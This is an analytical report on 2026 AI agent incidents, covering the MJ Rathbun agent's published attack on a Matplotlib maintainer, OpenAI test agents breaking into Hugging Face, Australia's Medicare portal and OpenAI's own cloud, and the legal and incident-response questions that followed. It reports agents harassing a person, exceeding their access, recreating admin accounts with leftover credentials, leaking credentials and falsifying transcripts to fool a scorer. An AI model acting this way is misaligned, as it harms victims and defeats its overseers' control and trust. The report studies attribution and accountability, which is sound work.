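Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness with a "heartbeat" that wakes an agent at regular intervals to work through a checklist. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how people set the agents' beliefs, personalities and posting rules in configuration files. It also reports that people got around the site's agent verification to run spam campaigns. For a time, a security flaw let people post directly as any agent on the site without running one themselves.

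Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure how much people were steering the accounts. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly regular intervals, while a person's prompts would disrupt them. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours have a coefficient of about 0.18. Gaps of 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 14 hours have the same average but a coefficient of about 1.44.

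Li collected 226,938 posts over 14 days. Of the 55,932 accounts in the data, Li could classify the 9,838 that had posted at least five times. Li counted the 15.3% of these with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% above 1.0 as human-influenced, and left the other 29.9% undecided. None of six viral topics, including consciousness and Crustafarianism, began with a clearly regular account.

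The 54.8% is a poor estimate of the share of accounts that people were steering. An agent may wake regularly but post only sometimes. If it posts at random on a fraction *p* of its wake-ups, the coefficient is √(1 − *p*), so it must post on more than three quarters of them to score below 0.5. An outage can raise the coefficient even more. Moltbook went offline after researchers found the security flaw. Li puts the outage at 44 hours, but the times given in the paper are almost 68 hours apart. An agent with 20 gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours would have a coefficient of about 1.44 and look human-influenced, unless the calculation excluded the outage.

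Li had no accounts to test the method on that were known to be autonomous or human-prompted, and relied mainly on what happened after the outage. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% were irregular, which Li took as a sign that people had returned first. But Li also writes that heartbeat-driven agents resumed before their operators re-engaged, which contradicts this. Every agent needed new login credentials, so the order of return may mostly show which owners were paying attention.

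Irregular timing is also common in accounts that are plainly automated. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) examined the 100 most active accounts that were still running at the end of their study. They classified 99 as irregular, yet the busiest had performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is too short for a person to have been typing each comment. They counted comments as well as posts, so their results are not directly comparable with Li's.

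A regular rhythm also doesn't show that an agent chose its own goals. A person could tell it once, in its configuration file, to promote a token every four hours. Li's method might detect people who keep prompting an agent, but it would miss a one-time instruction like that.

Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, argue that nobody can tell from public data whether an individual post was autonomous, because a private instruction could have produced the same post. They make a partial exception for an agent that responds to an unexpected event faster than a person could write an instruction, since it is more likely to have acted alone. Even then, a standing instruction could have told it how to respond to events of that kind. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) likewise concludes that public traces alone cannot show how much of the activity on Moltbook is prompted by people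 and how much is autonomous, which is a safer conclusion than Li's percentages.

### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an account called MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's volunteer maintainers, rejected it. Willison (2026) reports that the account responded with a link to a blog post it had written attacking Shambaugh for his supposed prejudice.

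Shambaugh's series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on his blog The Shamblog, investigates the 1,100-word attack on him. Public GitHub records showed that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This is strong evidence that software was running the account, but a person could still have sent the software a one-line order. Shambaugh also looked for clues in the hours of activity, but concluded that they mostly reflected when American users were writing to the agent.

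The operator later came forward anonymously and, in a statement quoted by The Shamblog, said the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. The operator had used models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

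The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One line of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the context suggests a "not" is missing. After the agent reported negative reactions, the operator told it only to act more professionally.

The operator also shared SOUL.md, the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained the line "Don't stand down", along with instructions to push back when necessary but not to be an asshole. The agent was allowed to edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the combative lines had appeared, so the agent may have written some of its own instructions.

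Several details support the operator's account. The agent researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could have by hand, and the posts contained obvious hallucinations. They also read like AI writing, whereas the operator's statement had spelling mistakes and a different voice. The agent later apologised and did not attack anyone else, which would be odd for a troll.

But the operator was anonymous, could have invented the file, and had a reason to play down their own role. They could have messaged the agent at any time, and they let it run for six days after the attack. Someone also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story going viral, although Shambaugh thinks an unrelated opportunist was more likely responsible.

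Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was only pretending to be an agent. The evidence of automation strongly supports the low figure for a pretender. The split between the other two is much less certain because it depends heavily on the operator's word. Shambaugh also cites a Tsinghua University study as estimating that people posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity. That appears to be Li's figure, which is actually the share of classifiable accounts with irregular timing.

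### Tests available to an outsider

An outsider can test a public agent in several ways, but some of the most useful evidence is in the operator's hands.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Posting rhythm | Activity that no person could sustain | A brief order, or a person's standing instructions |
| Replies under surprise | Text that nobody had time to write | Standing instructions, or a quick choice between drafts |
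| Editing and selection | What the operator changed or rejected | Nearly everything, if only the final posts are public |
| Control of keys and money | Who could publish, pay or stop the agent | Whether that person used this power |
| Published logs | Instructions, private messages and rejected drafts | Anything the operator left out or forged |

Someone could test the agent with an unexpected question that depends on a long document published minutes earlier. A detailed, relevant answer within seconds would be good evidence that a model wrote it, but a slow one would be little evidence of a person, because the agent might have been waiting for its next scheduled run.

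Before MJ Rathbun's operator came forward, Shambaugh asked anyone claiming to own the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of its accounts. This is a good way to expose false claims of ownership, but anyone who passes this test has also shown that they could have published the attack themselves. Dodge reports that a scammer hacked Ayrey, so the known operator is not always the person behind a post.

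Logs are the most informative of these sources if they include every draft and every message from a person. An operator can make them harder to alter by having the harness send each entry to an independent archive as soon as it is written. The archive would still miss an instruction that somebody gave through another channel. In the MJ Rathbun case, Shambaugh had only the GitHub activity, the agent's posts and what the operator chose to share. He asked for the history of SOUL.md, which could have shown when the combative lines appeared, but the operator supplied only one version.

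## Who must respond, and how a finding of autonomy changes it

The operator of MJ Rathbun let the agent run for six days after it attacked Shambaugh. A company with an intruder in its network can't wait for an operator to come forward, and its first steps are much the same either way. Whether a person or an AI chose the target matters more to the police, developers and regulators who respond next.

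### What does not wait for the answer

The victim has to contain the intrusion, replace any credentials the intruder may have seen and preserve the evidence. Rebuilding a compromised machine removes the intruder but also destroys evidence, so responders should copy the disk and memory first. If an AI may be involved, they should also keep the text it read and wrote, because a planted instruction in a document may be the only sign that an outsider redirected the agent.

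Hugging Face responded to the July 2026 intrusion without knowing whose agents had broken in. By the time it announced the intrusion on 16 July, it had shut the agents out and contacted law enforcement.

Credentials need special care because agents can share them quickly. OpenAI reports that one of its agents posted 14 Hugging Face users' credentials to a message board that other agents could read. On 19 July, agents in a separate test, running on a different model, found key material and credential-forging code that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems. They used these to regain administrator access. Victims should therefore replace both their credentials and the keys used to issue them.

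Hosting companies will hold some of the evidence and may routinely delete old logs. In the United States, the authorities can require a provider to keep its records for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek a court order. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime lets one member country ask another to have data preserved. The convention's hacking offences cover only intentional acts, so a request could meet objections once investigators have concluded that no person intended the attack. It makes sense to send these requests while that question is still open.

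Duties to notify the authorities also start early. Under EU data protection law, a company has 72 hours to report a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, operators of important services have 24 hours to send an early warning of a significant incident. Where applicable, the warning must indicate whether they suspect "unlawful or malicious acts". An agent that broke in while looking for a file does not fit this description well. A victim with only its own logs would do best to report its suspicion and correct the report later if necessary.

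### How the finding changes who acts

| | A person directed the AI | A developer's own system exceeded its task | Nobody can find a responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | Identify and arrest the person | Check that nobody ordered or knowingly allowed the attack | Keep the case open and seize the machines |
| Developer | Ban the account and preserve its records | Stop every run, lock away the model and tell the victims | Search its records for matching activity |
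| Hosting company | Suspend the account and preserve its data | The same, and warn customers whose machines the agent used | Copy the disk, then disconnect the machine |
| Regulator | Review how the victim protected its data | Review the developer's safeguards and how quickly it disclosed the incident | Compare reports from several victims |
| State | Ask other states for help in finding the person | Investigate the developer and notify other affected states | Ask the state where the machine is to investigate |

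Some of these are legal duties in some countries, and others are only what each party is best placed to do.

The police are most useful when a person directed the AI. BOSSAI's operator, for example, ran the models he attacked with on his own equipment, so no developer could ban him. An arrest can stop such a person, and the prospect of one may deter others. But if nobody ordered the attack, arresting someone does not stop the agent. Whoever controls the agent has to stop it, while the police investigate whether the agent was really given a harmless task, as claimed.

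A customer's agent can also exceed its task. The customer can then stop the harness, and the developer can cut off access to the model. Investigators should contact both, because the customer may be asleep or may not know that the agent is still running.

When nobody can find a responsible party, the hosting company may be the only one able to stop the agent. The company should copy the disk before disconnecting the machine, because the disk may contain the agent's instructions. Foreign police usually can't seize the machine, so the country where it is located has to investigate, and should warn other countries if their organisations appear in the agent's files.

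### How OpenAI stopped its agents

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but OpenAI's tests continued, and only OpenAI could stop them. On 19 July, agents gained control of a cluster of computers in OpenAI's own cloud and opened connections that may have exposed part of its internal systems to the internet.

| July 2026 | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| 19 to 20 | Stopped the active runs of ExploitGym, the hacking test, and then blocked new ones. Removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories that they had used for messages. Told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible. |
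| 21 | Announced the incident publicly. |
| 23 | By this date, staff had reported all work with the main model's family shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the weights. |
| 25 | Stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. |
| 29 | Found another saved version from the same family, still in light use, and shut it down. |

The last entry shows that one order to stop is not enough, and that a developer has to search for every copy of a model, including models trained from the original. Six days after staff had reported everything shut down, a version of the model was still running, though nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that this version was attacking anyone.

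OpenAI moved the weights to restricted storage instead of destroying them. This is sensible because the model is also evidence, and investigators may want to rerun it under the same conditions to see whether it behaves the same way. OpenAI likewise preserved the files its agents had stored on another company's platform, then removed them from public view.

The developer of an open-weight model could stop offering the download, but people who already had the model could keep running it. So the authorities would have to find the particular machine behind an attack.

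### What prosecutors and victims have to prove

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main US federal law against hacking. Its central offences require someone to have accessed a computer intentionally and without authorisation. Some provisions punish an intruder who causes damage recklessly, or even without meaning to, but only if the access itself was intentional.

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so prosecutors can't charge it. If a person told the agent to break in, prosecutors can charge that person, because federal law punishes someone who wilfully causes a criminal act as if they had performed it. If the person gave the agent a harmless task, prosecutors would need to find somebody else who intended the break-in. OpenAI's staff knew in late June that agents were scanning OpenAI's research network, but knowing this is not the same as intending the agents to enter another company's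 systems.

Schneier compared the Hugging Face attack to the Morris worm. In 1991 an appeals court upheld Robert Morris's conviction, although he had not meant to do so much damage. The court held that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorised access, but not the damage. In a case against OpenAI, intent to gain access would be the harder part to prove.

Victims can also sue under the Act, but only for violations of it and not for negligent software design. Hugging Face would more likely have to sue for negligence under state law. It would have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm and that this failure caused a loss, but not that anyone wanted the attack. The most important evidence would be the warnings OpenAI's staff received before the attack and what they did about them. The agents' reasoning would matter less than it does for attribution.

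Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful, but the law usually concerns products that a company has supplied to others. OpenAI kept the main model for internal research, although the Pennsylvania attorney general's office said in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that the company had "released" an experimental model. A product liability claim based on the main model would therefore be difficult. The EU's new product liability directive covers software, but only for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and only individuals can claim under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not.

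### Reporting duties and their thresholds

Duties to report an incident don't depend on intent either, but many serious incidents fall below the reporting thresholds. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

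Under the law as enacted, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. No one has reported that the Hugging Face attack caused either. An incident also counts if a catastrophic risk materialises, which generally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The law includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight as one way this could happen. If an attack is large enough, whether the developer has to report it could therefore depend on a finding about execution autonomy.

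SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents falsified transcripts to fool a scorer they expected to face. A regulator could argue that this qualifies, but would still have to show the increase in risk.

Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, grave and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property and violations of fundamental rights. Makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, have a separate duty to report to national authorities, normally within 15 days. A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, calls for a first report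 on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

But the Act does not generally apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was never released. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was a commercial model, but OpenAI was testing it without its usual safeguards. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the Act required a report.

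### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on a law against unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices and on the law of public nuisance. The state can win without proving that OpenAI wanted its agents to attack anyone.

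The complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It argues that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

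California wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards.

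Pusateri's first point is a weak defence against a claim that the problem was foreseeable, because if every major lab knew about it, OpenAI had more reason to expect it. His second point is stronger as evidence that OpenAI has improved since July, but it does not show whether the company's precautions were adequate at the time.

The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. The state says the company answered subpoenas with public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Pusateri says OpenAI has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will keep doing so. A court may have to settle the dispute before anyone outside OpenAI can check the figure of 80.

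The complaint is less convincing on how OpenAI discovered the attack. It says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it. This leaves out the internal alert of 19 July, which led OpenAI to its own agents before it contacted Hugging Face about them. OpenAI's monitoring did eventually work, though the delay was still serious.

### The Medicare portal

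A breach in Australia is a better example of an agent with a harmless task, because OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. On 19 June the agent failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

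OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, it emailed a public tip inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. Staff did not see the email until the following afternoon. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials. OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the government added to it by having no better way to receive such a message.

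In the email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised on 29 September and acknowledged that it should have responded better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also apologised to a parliamentary inquiry.

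A 15-day limit like the one in California's SB 53, counted from 12 August, would have required OpenAI to report the breach by 27 August. But SB 53 itself would probably not have required a report, since there is no sign that anyone was hurt.

In September Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges (Associated Press, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, 2026). Bot Mutiny cites a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties. When a journalist asked whether this was because OpenAI had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

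On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident, but it has not published the review. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027 and create a regulator that can penalise AI companies for failing to report incidents quickly or refusing independent checks of their models. The Associated Press's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026) reports that the new standards would apply to all frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia.

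### Does existing law leave a gap?

Some people argue that an AI's autonomy should never reduce the responsibility of those who built or ran it. This is California's position. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because the companies are so rich that fines hardly affect them.

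In a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that cybersecurity frameworks built around human adversaries and identifiable operators are already under strain, and that systems operating continuously and at scale will strain them further.

Neither side wants to blame the agent instead of people. They disagree mainly about whether current law can hold those people liable. Civil law probably can, and California's case will be an early test. Criminal law seems to leave a gap when nobody intended the break-in, even if the company could have prevented it.

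Australia is considering a "failure to prevent" offence to fill that gap. A company responsible for developing a model would commit the offence if the model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia already has a similar offence for companies that fail to prevent foreign bribery. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone wanted the agent to break in. But the review's wording covers the company that developed the model, so it might not cover a careless customer who set an agent running. It is also unclear what steps would be reasonable for the developer of an open-weight model that somebody else later modified.

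Heavier penalties could also make developers less willing to report incidents. The Australian review recommends exploring protections for companies that disclose them, based on existing limits on how the government may use information about cyber incidents. These protections would work best if they covered the report but left the company liable for the conduct it describes. Otherwise a company could avoid responsibility for a reckless test by reporting it promptly.

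European governments may also be unable to stop the model, even if they can demand a report. According to Csernatoni and Pawlak, a US export-control order in early July 2026 required Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models, which in effect disabled them for all customers. No European government has comparable control over a model that an American company keeps on its own computers. Csernatoni and Pawlak recommend that the EU monitor agents in real time and reduce its dependence on American models. Until that happens, a European victim of a runaway American agent depends heavily on the developer's cooperation.

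### What each mistake costs

If investigators wrongly blame a person, that person may lose an account, a job or their liberty. The web developer whose copy of Claude an attacker stole could have been an early suspect. A wrong accusation can also leave the agent running, because nobody is looking for the machine or the test behind the attack while the police pursue a person.

An AI system can do more damage if the victim does not realize it is still running, as the Hugging Face case shows. It is unclear when Hugging Face noticed the OpenAI server name in its evidence, but if it had contacted OpenAI on 16 July, OpenAI might have stopped the agents before they took over part of its own cloud. A victim that finds signs of an AI agent should therefore send its evidence to the major developers at once, even if it believes a criminal is behind the attack.

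A developer should be willing to stop a suspicious run on evidence far too weak to charge anyone with a crime, because it can restart the test the next day if the suspicion proves wrong. If OpenAI had stopped the ExploitGym run on 27 June, it would have lost some results and some time.
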